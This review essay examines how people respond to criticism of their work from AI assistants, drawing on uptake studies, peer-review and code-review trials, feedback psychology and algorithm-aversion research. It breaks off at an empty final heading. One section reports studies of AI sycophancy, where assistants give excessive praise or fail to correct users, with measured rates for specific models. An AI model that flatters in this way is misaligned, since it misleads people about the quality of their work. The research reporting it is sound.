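# Do people act on criticism of their own work from AI assistants?

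## What counts as heeding criticism, and how it is measured

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer requests in ordinary language. Many people now use them to critique work. A student might paste in an essay before handing it in, and a software team might set an assistant to comment on every proposed code change, whether or not the programmer wants comments. Criticism here means a statement that something in a person's work is wrong or should be better, with or without a proposed fix. Research on what people do with such criticism is young and draws on older work on the psychology of feedback between people and on how people use advice from machines. It also uses several different measures from those fields, so two studies can seem to disagree when they have only measured different things.

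Suppose a graduate student drafts an essay arguing that a city's new bus lanes cut road deaths, and asks an assistant whether the argument holds up. The assistant replies that the central argument fails, because deaths fell just as fast in neighbouring towns that built no bus lanes. The student might ignore the criticism and leave the essay unchanged. They might accept it and delete the claim. They might repair the argument in a way the assistant never proposed, say by comparing streets with and without bus lanes in the same city. Or they might keep the claim and explain in a footnote that the comparison is unfair because the neighbouring towns lowered their speed limits that year.

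Heeding a criticism means weighing it on its merits, whether the result is a change or a reasoned refusal. The student who writes the footnote has done this. Deleting the claim without looking at the neighbouring towns doesn't count as heeding, even though a comparison of the two drafts would show exactly the change the assistant recommended. The opposite fault is discounting, which means giving a criticism less weight than its accuracy warrants.

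The student may also resent the reply and still respond in any of these ways. In the blog post *Lessons in criticality*, a writer describes their horror and indignation when they asked ChatGPT and Claude whether their writing was deep and both said it was not. People who feel hurt like this may still revise. *Ask Me or Tell Me?* (2021), a paper on design feedback from strangers online, cites earlier findings that negative feedback makes people feel bad, especially when it contradicts their view of themselves, and that longer and less positive feedback predicts more rounds of redesign. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), a low overall score likewise led writers to revise more. The same paper warns that too much negative feedback discourages people who already doubt their writing, so more negative feedback probably increases revision only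 up to a point.

### Four measurements

Researchers measure four things. Approval is how favourably people rate an assistant or its reply. Stated intention is what they say they will do to the work. Uptake is the share of criticisms followed by a matching change in the work. The fourth measure is the quality of the finished work, which needs a judge other than its author.

Approval is the easiest measure to collect, but the least direct measure of whether people act on criticism. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions that people made with AI advice, and argue that ratings of trust do not show whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Someone may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have little choice. Approval can also differ from results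 when the AI gives feedback on writing. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) detected no loss of quality in drafts written with the version of an assistant that different participants had rated lowest in a separate discussion task.

Intentions are closer to action, but people overstate them. In 2024 the organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tested a tool that sent reviewers (the researchers who judge submitted papers) AI comments on the reviews they had just written. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of those reviewers for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* In the survey, 78.4% reported that they intended to revise and 56.9% said they had done so; one reviewer who had not revised blamed laziness. Both figures are self-reports, and the question for the first was only whether people had considered revising,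 which is a lower bar than intending to. Using the conference's own records, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that reviewers changed only 26.6% of the reviews that received AI comments. Some of the gap between 57% and 27% may come from who chose to answer the survey.

Measuring uptake requires deciding which changes count as a response to the feedback. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, followed 13,037 university students who wrote practice questions and other study materials for one another, with a different form of AI help in each of three semesters. They counted an edit after the AI's involvement as uptake, but acknowledge that such an edit does not show that the student used any particular suggestion. When students received a fixed list of comments, only an immediate move to editing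 counted, and uptake was 18.8%. When the platform walked students through choosing and discussing suggestions, any later edit counted, and uptake was 28.9%. I would not put much weight on the exact size of that difference, since the higher figure came from the looser rule.

A stricter rule can instead undercount how often people act on criticism. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of comments on open-source software, counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later edit changed the same line, brought it closer to the suggested code than to the original, and survived into the merged version. This rule excludes coincidental edits, but it also excludes cases where the programmer agreed with the comment and solved the problem differently. Such cases made up 24.0% of a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions.

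A programmer may change the line a comment refers to without fixing the fault. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should reject any quantity of zero or below. A programmer reformats the line, the comment on it becomes "outdated", and the function still accepts minus three. Alenezi built artificial code histories in which the true state of each fault was known. A rule that treated a changed line as a resolved comment wrongly passed 72.9% of the states in which the fault was still there. Because the histories were artificial, this figure does not estimate how often the rule fails in real projects.

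Uptake isn't a reliable measure of quality either. In one of the semesters that Alsaiari and colleagues studied, students had to open the AI panel themselves, and only 32 of 15,548 pieces of work counted as uptake. Uptake was about a hundred times higher in the semester with the fixed list of comments, but fellow students rated that semester's finished materials slightly lower, at 4.19 out of 5 against 4.24. The two semesters had different cohorts and students weren't randomly assigned, so this isn't evidence that ignoring an assistant helps.

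### Net uptake

People also revise their work without criticism from an AI, for example after rereading it the next morning or hearing from a colleague. A study that attributes every revision after an AI comment to that comment therefore includes revisions that would have happened anyway. Net uptake corrects for this by subtracting the revision rate among comparable people who got no AI criticism from the rate among people who did.

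In the ICLR trial, Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned reviews to receive AI comments or not, and counted a review as updated if its text changed by more than a trivial amount. Because the AI comments arrived about an hour after a reviewer posted, the researchers ignored edits that the control group made within the first hour. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the controls. Subtracting the control rate gives a net uptake of about 17 percentage points, so roughly a third of the revisions in the group that received comments would probably have happened anyway.

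Even this comparison slightly overstates the tool's effect. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 reviews in the feedback group that were sent nothing, mostly because the system classified them as needing no comments, while the control group still includes similarly good reviews. Counting every review assigned to the feedback group, and assuming none of those 3,521 changed, the rate is 22.4% and net uptake falls to 13 points. The true effect of being assigned to the tool is somewhat higher, since a few of the 3,521 presumably did change.

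Uptake counts criticisms, while net uptake counts people, or in this case reviews, so a reviewer who fixes one vague sentence adds as much to net uptake as one who acts on all four comments. Net uptake measures how much revising the criticism caused. Judging whether the revisions were wise requires a separate assessment.

### Valid and invalid criticism

Assistants are sometimes wrong, so acting on their criticism is sometimes a mistake. Over-acceptance means changing the work in response to a criticism that is wrong. Justified rejection means declining a criticism because it is wrong or does not apply. The table shows the possible outcomes, using an invented case in which an author receives 100 comments, 60 of them valid, and acts on 40, 35 of them valid.

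| | Author acts on it | Author does not act on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid criticism** | Useful change: 35 | Missed improvement: 25 | 60 |
| **Invalid criticism** | Over-acceptance: 5 | Justified rejection: 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The author acted on 40 of the 100 comments, an uptake of 40%. These were 35 of the 60 valid comments (58%) and 5 of the 40 invalid ones (12.5%). The author also correctly rejected the other 35 invalid comments, so 70 of the 100 decisions were correct.

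If a second author acts on 70 of the same comments, 40 valid and 30 invalid, uptake rises to 70%. This author makes five more useful changes than the first but also 25 more harmful or pointless ones, and decides correctly on only 50 comments. A perfect judge would act on exactly 60% of these comments, so any higher uptake must include some over-acceptance.

The relation is easy to write down. If *v* is the share of comments that are valid, *a* the uptake of valid comments and *b* the acceptance of invalid ones, then

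uptake = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*.

For the first author this is 0.6 × 0.583 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.40. Many pairs of *a* and *b* give the same total. The total also changes when the critic improves but the author's judgment stays the same. If 90% of the comments were valid, the first author's uptake would be 54%. Comparing two assistants by uptake alone therefore mixes up how accurate their comments are with how well people judge those comments.

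Uptake can fall even as people get better at judging suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 made eight suggestions on each. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, including one that offered a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason for each choice accepted 86% and 41%. Overall uptake was therefore about 64% rather than 73%, which on its own would suggest that writing reasons made students less receptive. But their judgement improved, almost entirely because they accepted fewer flawed suggestions; the small rise for sound suggestions was within chance.

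The table still records people's decisions, not their reasons. A person who doesn't read the comments will never accept a flawed one. Some students in the experiment wrote "Not really necessary" beside all the flawed suggestions. They were right to reject them, but showed little sign of having weighed them.

Filling in the table also requires knowing which criticisms are valid. Tao and colleagues knew because they had planted the flaws. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses questions that people answer first alone and then again after seeing a chatbot's advice, so the researchers can check whether switching was right. Real work seldom has known correct answers to check against. In the code review sample, the suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of the unadopted cases and unnecessary or already dealt with in another 16.4%. If those labels are right, nearly half of the apparent resistance was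 justified rejection. But the labels rest largely on developers' replies, and developers have an interest in being right. A comment can also be partly valid, as when the diagnosis is correct but the suggested fix is bad.

### Solicited criticism, candour and sycophancy

Criticism is solicited if the person asked for it, as the student with the bus lanes did, and unsolicited otherwise. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) argues that unrequested help can imply that the recipient can't do the task alone, and that people may defend themselves by rejecting the help or thinking less of the helper. If so, people could respond differently to the same criticism depending on whether they asked for it.

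But people who ask for criticism also differ from those who don't. In *The most valuable AI contribution is the quality of the challenge* (2026), an academic describes asking Claude for an honest assessment of a draft article after losing the ability to see its weaknesses, and changing the paper as a result. Someone in that position is already inclined to revise. Such people may also be rare. When the students in the Queensland study had to open the AI panel themselves, they did not use it for 99% of drafts. High uptake among people who ask is therefore weak evidence of how others would respond to criticism.

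The criticism people receive depends on the assistant's candour, or its readiness to state the faults it finds in their work. Sycophancy is its tendency to agree with or praise users beyond what the facts support. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea from early descriptions of models repeating users' preferred answers to a broader notion that includes social behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts groundless praise and the failure to correct a user as sycophancy, even where the assistant states nothing false, but excludes politeness, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement.

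*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may disagree with someone while still praising them too much. An assistant could tell the student that the bus-lane argument fails and call the essay brilliant in the same reply. The researchers estimate how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and the ability expected of that user, and count only the excess. By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, which is surely closer to an essay's argument. Candid criticism can also be inaccurate, since an assistant can freely report faults that are not there.

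### What each kind of study can show

Some experiments keep the feedback fixed and change only the source label (what recipients are told about who wrote it). This design can isolate a bias for or against machines, but it cannot show how people respond to actual differences between AI and human criticism. Many of these experiments also collect only ratings.

Experiments that vary an assistant's candour can show what candour causes, such as lower approval or heavier revision. But instructing an assistant to be more critical tends to change its tone as well, which makes it hard to know whether people reacted to the candour or the tone.

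Randomised trials on real work provide the best evidence of net uptake. They can also measure quality if graders score the results without knowing which drafts had AI feedback. They rarely establish whether each comment was valid, and most follow people through only one task, so they provide little evidence about whether people learn to judge criticism better.

Records of deployed tools cover far more people than experiments do, and those people are working on things they care about, but there is usually no control group. The records show what people changed but seldom why. A programmer who reads a comment, checks it and correctly rejects it can look the same in the records as one who never opened it.

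## How people seek and receive criticism from other people

Records of deployed tools seldom show why someone ignored a comment. Psychologists were studying this long before AI assistants existed, mostly in workplaces and classrooms, where the critic is a supervisor, teacher or colleague.

### The costs of asking

In *Feedback as an Individual Resource* (1983), the organisational researchers Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings argued that employees look for information about how they are doing, rather than just waiting for their annual review, because it reduces their uncertainty and helps them reach their goals. Sometimes they ask someone directly, and sometimes they watch for signs, such as how long the boss takes to reply or who gets invited to an important meeting. Ashford and Cummings called both feedback-seeking.

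Asking for criticism takes effort, since employees have to find the right person and a good moment. It can also embarrass them, because the request may reveal doubt or incompetence to the person who decides on promotions. Watching for signs of what others think avoids the embarrassment, but people easily misread those signs. Later researchers in this tradition gave more weight to the pain of hearing bad news about oneself, which people feel even if nobody else learns the answer.

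The argument amounts to a comparison. A person asks for criticism when

*V* > *E* + *F* + *P*,

where *V* is the value they expect from the information, *E* the effort of getting it, *F* the loss of face and *P* the pain of bad news. Nobody measures these on a common scale, so the formula is only a shorthand, but it helps to show what a new kind of critic would change. Take the graduate student with the essay on bus lanes. Their supervisor knows the field and will mark the essay, so the supervisor's criticism would be worth a lot. For the same reason, showing the supervisor a weak draft is costly. The student may end up asking a friend who knows less, or nobody. Weak performers are in a particularly awkward position, because they have the most to learn from asking and also the most to lose.

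Feedback also differs depending on whether people asked for it. Fox School of Business' *Seek and Ye Shall Find* summarises a study by Subodha Kumar and colleagues of about 11,000 feedback exchanges in four organisations. Employees who asked tended to receive lower scores, but more detailed and more positively framed comments. They were also more likely to ask again, even after a low score. The scores may be lower because colleagues are franker when asked, or because people ask more often when their work is going badly, and it is hard to tell which from records of this sort.

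### Attention to the task and attention to the self

Criticism doesn't always help the person who receives it. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 estimates of the effect of feedback, meaning information about how well someone performed. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put the average recipient ahead of about 66% of people who received none. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, and chance variation in small samples could not explain this.

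The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular case. If the effects followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.41 and a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the mean. The average also depends on which studies a reviewer includes. The Center for Evidence-Based Management reports both the 0.41 figure and one of 0.73 from the education researcher John Hattie, who drew on 23 meta-analyses. It also reports that Kluger and DeNisi's estimates came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants. Many of the 607 estimates therefore describe the same people and aren't independent.

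Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain the variation. It starts from the gap between a person's performance and the standard they are aiming for. Someone who learns of a gap can work harder to close it, lower the standard, reject the feedback or give up on the goal. Their response depends partly on where the feedback directs their limited attention. It may direct their attention to the details of how to do the task, to the task as a whole and how hard they are trying, or to themselves, including what the result implies about their ability and how others see them.

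Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped less the more it drew attention to the self. Suppose a critic tells the student that deaths fell just as fast in towns without bus lanes. That is a claim the student can check. If the critic instead says that the student doesn't understand causal arguments, this may be equally true, but the student may spend the next hour wondering whether they belong in graduate school. This worry takes attention away from the essay. It also gives the student a reason to repair their self-image in an easier way, such as by turning to a task they are good at.

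In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi wrote that they had found no average difference between the effects of information about failure and information about success, so the harm does not come from negative feedback as such. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, list averages from the 1996 meta-analysis that fit the theory better. Feedback that posed little threat to self-esteem had a mean effect of 0.47, compared with 0.08 for feedback that posed a large threat. The mean effect was 0.09 for feedback with praise and 0.34 for feedback without it. The result for praise fits the theory if praise, like insult, makes people think about themselves. A critic who opens by praising the author's brilliance may therefore make the criticism that follows less useful.

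On the same list, feedback from a computer had a larger effect than other feedback, 0.41 compared with 0.23. This too would make sense if people worry less about being judged when feedback comes from a computer. But the two figures come from different studies, which also differed in their tasks, and computers in studies from before 1996 typically reported scores or right answers on simple exercises. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary and thought that the influence of the type of task was still poorly understood.

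### What people do with bad news

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), the economists David Eil and Justin Rao studied how people respond to bad news about themselves. They ranked people in groups of ten by their score on an intelligence test or by how attractive others found them. Participants estimated their own rank, learned whether they stood above or below a randomly chosen member of their group, and then revised their estimate.

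This design is useful because probability theory gives a correct answer. Someone with no idea of their rank should expect to be at 5.5, halfway between first and tenth. Their estimate should move to about 7.3 if they learn that they rank below one randomly chosen member, or to about 3.7 if they learn that they rank above that person. A person who moves to 3.7 after good news but only to 6 after bad news is discounting the bad news.

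Eil and Rao found that people revised their beliefs fairly accurately after good news about their rank. After bad news, their revisions were much more erratic and depended less on the strength of the evidence, and they became averse to learning more. None of this happened in a control version in which the rank reflected nothing they cared about.

The evidence that people discount bad news about themselves in particular is mixed. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2019) compared how people updated their beliefs after news about their own ability, news about money, and news of no importance to them. People departed from the correct rule for updating in much the same way in all three cases, so Coutts cautioned against blaming such errors on a wish to protect the ego.

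In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach report five studies of learning with 1,674 participants. Participants answered questions that had two possible answers, and the researchers told them whether they were right or wrong. Either response revealed the correct answer, but a later test showed that people who were told they were wrong had learned less. Participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which suggests that they stopped paying attention when the failure was their own.

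Learning from "wrong" takes an extra step, because people have to remember their answer and then reverse it, but Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found the same result in a version where learning from failure took less mental work. Most criticism of an essay or a program contains more than the word "wrong". A later replication, *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated by Loss-Framing and Corrective Feedback*, reproduced the deficit but found that it was smaller when the feedback included the correct answer. The deficit may also be smaller for criticism that comes with a proposed fix, as an assistant's usually does.

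People can also avoid the critic. *Shopping for Confirmation* (Green, Gino and Staats, 2016) followed about 250 employees of a food-processing company in the western United States. Every December from 2012 to 2014, the employees rated themselves and one another, and every January they listed the colleagues in their network. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague from their network the following year if that colleague had rated them lower than they rated themselves. Those whose work required them to keep dealing with the critic instead sought out new colleagues who had little connection to their usual circle. Employees who did this performed worse over the next year.

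In the field data, these relationships may already have been cooling, and the low rating may have been a symptom. An experiment with 305 students avoids that problem. Each student wrote a short story and rated its creativity out of ten, and a partner then gave it a rating two points higher or two points lower. After the higher rating, 70.1% wanted the same partner's advice in a later trivia contest, compared with 56.2% after the lower one. Green and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment in which the favourable partner merely agreed with the student's own rating, which suggests that the difference wasn't just due to the appeal of flattery. The effect disappeared when students first had a chance to affirm their own worth, which supports the idea that they were reacting to a threat.

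Another reason for caution about this work is that Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in connection with four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. An independent replication would therefore be more useful than usual.

### Who wants criticism

Even so, people sometimes prefer criticism to praise. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) tested whether people want more criticism as they gain experience. They recruited 81 students, some active in campus environmental groups (the experts) and some not (the novices), and had them list what they did for the environment. The students then chose whether a consultant would comment on their effective actions or their ineffective ones. Among the experts, 92% chose the ineffective ones, as did 74% of the novices.

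Two weeks later, the researchers randomly gave each student positive or negative feedback on their recycling, regardless of which kind they had asked for. They then asked how much of a possible $25 lottery prize the student would donate to Greenpeace. After negative feedback, experts pledged an average of $8.53 and novices $1.24. After positive feedback, experts pledged $2.92 and novices $8.31. Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that novices are still deciding whether the goal is for them, so praise encourages them to commit, and that experts have already committed, so they take criticism as a sign that they need to do more.

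Members of environmental groups differ from other students in many ways besides expertise, so the researchers made some women feel like experts in nail care and others like novices by changing the answer options in a question about how often they had manicures. All of the women made to feel like experts then chose to hear how they could improve, compared with 74% of those made to feel like novices. The choice may therefore depend on how expert people feel. If so, an experienced writer trying an unfamiliar genre might want praise again.

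These samples are small, and several results are barely statistically significant. The outcomes also differ from improving one's work. For example, a student who pledges money to Greenpeace after learning that they sort their recycling badly has shown motivation but hasn't improved their sorting. Finkelstein and Fishbach also deliberately kept the criticism mild and constructive, which may be why so many people chose it.

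### Two predictions for an AI critic

Asking an AI assistant for criticism takes less effort than asking a person, because the assistant answers at any hour. The loss of face should fall even more, since the assistant has no say in anyone's promotion and the student can show it five bad drafts in an evening without seeming slow. The pain of bad news probably falls less, because the essay is just as flawed whoever points it out. Ashford and Cummings's theory therefore predicts that people will ask an assistant for criticism more often than they ask colleagues, and will put less effort into defending themselves against the answer. Feedback intervention theory similarly suggests that the student can keep more attention on the essay if nobody's opinion of them is at stake.

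The opposite prediction is that people will care less about criticism from an assistant and act on it less. The student revises for the supervisor partly because the supervisor knows the standards of the field, and partly because the two will meet again next week. An assistant has less standing, and ignoring it damages no relationship. Some people also distrust algorithms' judgement in general. Criticism from an assistant may also be easier to avoid. An employee in the food-processing company had to rearrange their working relationships to escape a critic, whereas someone who dislikes an assistant's verdict can reword the question or try another assistant in seconds.

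Both predictions could be right, because one is mainly about whether people ask for criticism and the other is about whether they act on it. Suppose a student writes ten drafts, each with five faults that both a supervisor and an AI assistant would find. If the student shows two drafts to the supervisor and acts on 80% of the comments, that fixes 8 faults. If the student shows all ten to the assistant and acts on 30% of the comments, that fixes 15. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people could act on a smaller share of an assistant's comments and still fix more faults.

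### Whether people choose an AI as their critic

The best support for the first prediction comes from research on advice about personal problems. Vereckey, in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. Most people preferred a human adviser to an AI when the researchers described the two as similarly competent. The preference reversed when the problem was embarrassing, such as credit-card debt from frivolous spending rather than from medical bills. In one experiment, people writing about their own embarrassing financial or technical problem justified their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI.

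That is fairly direct evidence that people defend themselves less when no human is judging them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) likewise found, in research with 3,341 participants, that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving support from an AI than from a human. But neither group of researchers had an AI criticize anyone's work. Someone who admits to an AI that they overspent might still argue with it when it criticizes their essay.

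Evidence on criticism at work favours humans. *Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* (2024) reports two German experiments, the first with 263 people, about half of them students, and the second with 449 people, nearly all of them employed. Participants imagined receiving positive or negative feedback on an important task, either from a human supervisor or from an AI. *Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* gives these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

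| | Human, first study | AI, first study | Human, second study | AI, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the feedback as accurate | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Feels motivated to do better | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Accepts the source | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Would seek more feedback from it | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The gap in the last row is about one standard deviation in each study, while the gaps in the first two rows are about a quarter to a third of one. People were nearly as willing to believe the AI's feedback as the supervisor's, but much less willing to go back for more. They didn't rate the AI as less competent, but they felt more distant from it, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference.

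In the first study, negative feedback was a partial exception. People accepted it slightly more readily from the AI and found it slightly more motivating, which fits the face-saving argument. This advantage did not appear in the second study, which was larger and used the same procedure.

But participants in these experiments imagined an AI as their boss. Such an AI evaluates them for the employer, so asking it for feedback risks nearly as much loss of face as asking a human supervisor, and may also make them worry about surveillance. A student who privately pastes a draft into ChatGPT isn't being evaluated in this way and might be much more willing to ask again. Research on that choice has barely begun. *Driving mechanisms and impact effects of AI feedback-seeking behavior* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for studying why employees seek feedback from AI but doesn't yet report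 results. People may also act differently from how they say they would in imagined scenarios. The Queensland study of peer-written materials showed that students may leave an AI panel unopened even when asking is very easy.

### Whether machine criticism replaces or encourages human criticism

People who get criticism from an assistant might stop asking colleagues for it. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, showed 248 American office workers short scenarios in which they had completed a task with or without AI. The workers rated whether they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback on the task. They were less inclined to do so in the scenarios where they had used AI, especially for brainstorming. Among those scenarios, they were more inclined to turn to the colleague if the AI conversation took place in a workspace that colleagues could see.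 One possible reason is that the colleague could already see they needed help, so asking would reveal little more.

These workers all used AI at least a few times a week, and the researchers had screened out people who distrusted it, so the result may not hold for sceptics. The ratings also measure intentions rather than behaviour. Still, the finding fits the theory, because once an assistant has supplied the information, a colleague's criticism is less useful but just as hard to ask for.

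A much larger study points the other way. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How AI can make us more receptive to negative feedback* (2024) describes work by Tengjian Zou, Gokhan Ertug and Thomas Roulet on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. They analysed 1.5 million observations of more than 93,000 contestants between 2010 and 2018. An automatic judge tests each submitted program and reports whether it fails, but not how to fix it. Other contestants can also earn points by exposing an error in the program. The researchers found that contestants learned from the judge's failure reports, and that these reports also helped them learn more from failures exposed by other contestants. The second effect depended on how closely related the two tasks were.

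The proposed explanation is that a failure report from the machine makes people aware that they have something to learn, so they pay more attention to their peers as well. The records can't confirm this directly because they show contestants' results but not their motives. Failures also weren't assigned at random, so contestants who fail often may be attempting harder problems or practising more, which would also help them learn from their peers.

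The automatic judge ran fixed tests that caught nearly every error, and Roulet suggests that contestants trusted it for that reason. It was not a language model either, and an assistant's opinion of an essay is far easier to dispute. Cambridge Judge Business School nonetheless quotes the study's researchers predicting that people would be more likely to accept suggestions for a report or presentation from an AI than from a human, though the German experiments give little reason to expect that.

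The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The Codeforces judge reported that something was wrong but not what, so another person's criticism could still add a great deal. An assistant typically explains the fault and suggests a fix, which leaves less for a colleague to add. Codeforces contestants also received their peers' criticism without asking, while the office workers would have had to ask someone for it. An assistant could therefore make people better at using criticism they get without asking, but less likely to ask for it.

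## Why people discount or accept advice from machines

People who receive criticism from an AI assistant have to decide how much weight to give it. Most experiments on this decision use numerical advice, because researchers can then measure exactly how much a person's answer changes. The participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer.

### Weight on advice

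Researchers summarise the movement as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the graduate student guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and settles on 149. The student has moved 6 pounds out of a possible 20, so the weight on advice is 0.3. The measure runs from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely.

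How much weight advice deserves depends on the adviser. If the adviser is another participant chosen at random, neither person has reason to think their own guess is better, so the best general policy is to average the two, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it less because they favour their own first view. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) called this tendency egocentric discounting, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) put the typical weight in later research at 0.30 to 0.35. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's conclusion.

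People who discount advice mildly can still get most of its benefit. If a person and their adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent and average out to zero, giving the advice a weight of *w* multiplies the person's expected squared error by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². The optimal weight of 0.5 cuts the error to 50% of its original size, and a weight of 0.3 cuts it to 58%. But an average weight of 0.3 could also come from a group in which 40% of people ignore the advice and the rest give it a weight of 0.5. The group's expected squared error would then be 70% of its original size, and only the people who ignored the advice would do worse than they could have.

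### From numbers to finished work

Criticism of finished work is probably harder to accept than advice about a number. A guess at a stranger's weight takes seconds to make and is easy to change. The student may have spent weeks on the essay about bus lanes, so accepting criticism of it means doing more work and admitting a mistake, rather than just adjusting an estimate. The student can also move a guess 30% of the way towards an adviser's 163 pounds, but there may be no similar way to accept part of a criticism.

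Criticism usually comes with reasons that people can check. The student, for example, can look up road deaths in the neighbouring towns. If people discount numerical advice because they can't see the reasoning behind it, they should discount well-explained criticism less.

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) more closely resembles revising a piece of work. The 1,011 participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning jobs to workers of different speeds. When the fastest worker left, some participants received a tip that an algorithm had derived from earlier games: let the server cook twice, even though the server cooked slowly. Others received the tip that earlier players most often recommended, to let the server cook once. Between 24% and 48% of people followed the algorithm's tip, compared with 83% to 88% for the human one. Yet 19% of those who got the algorithm's tip reached the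 best possible result in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else.

The two tips gave different advice, so the gap doesn't show a bias against machines. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, went through comments from 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. Many thought the tip made no sense given how slow the server was. It only helped after people had reorganised the other jobs around it, so some tried it once, did worse and gave up. Revising an essay can be similar. A student who accepts that the comparison with other towns is fatal to their argument may have a worse draft for several days, until they have rebuilt the argument.

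### Losing confidence after a mistake

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people become averse largely because they see the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real former students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

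Before the predictions that counted, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, one made practice predictions and saw how accurate their own were, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Relying on the model would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own predictions, but those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it.

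The model's greater accuracy made surprisingly little difference. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the model forecast more accurately, yet this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors changed people's confidence in themselves less, and that change could have been due to chance.

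Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In another experiment, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, when people actually got about 2, so high expectations can't explain why they held errors against only the model. Participants also believed that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Someone who believes this can expect to correct their own errors but expect the machine to keep repeating its errors. If the same is true of criticism, one plainly wrong comment may make people ignore several good ones after it.

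### Keeping some control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could alter its output. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, knowing that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

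In a later experiment with 816 people, the amount of control hardly mattered as long as people had some. When they couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% when they could move them by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move them by only 2. A change of 2 percentiles barely corrects a model that is often wrong by 17, so people seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

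Authors who use an AI assistant nearly always have this kind of control. The student can accept the point about neighbouring towns and ignore the assistant's proposed rewrite, which should make the criticism easier to take. But people can also use this control badly. In the second experiment, 77% chose the model when they could overrule half of its predictions by any amount, compared with 47% when they couldn't change any. The group that could overrule the model made final predictions no more accurate than the other group's, partly because some of those who chose the model then changed its predictions so much.

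### When people prefer the algorithm

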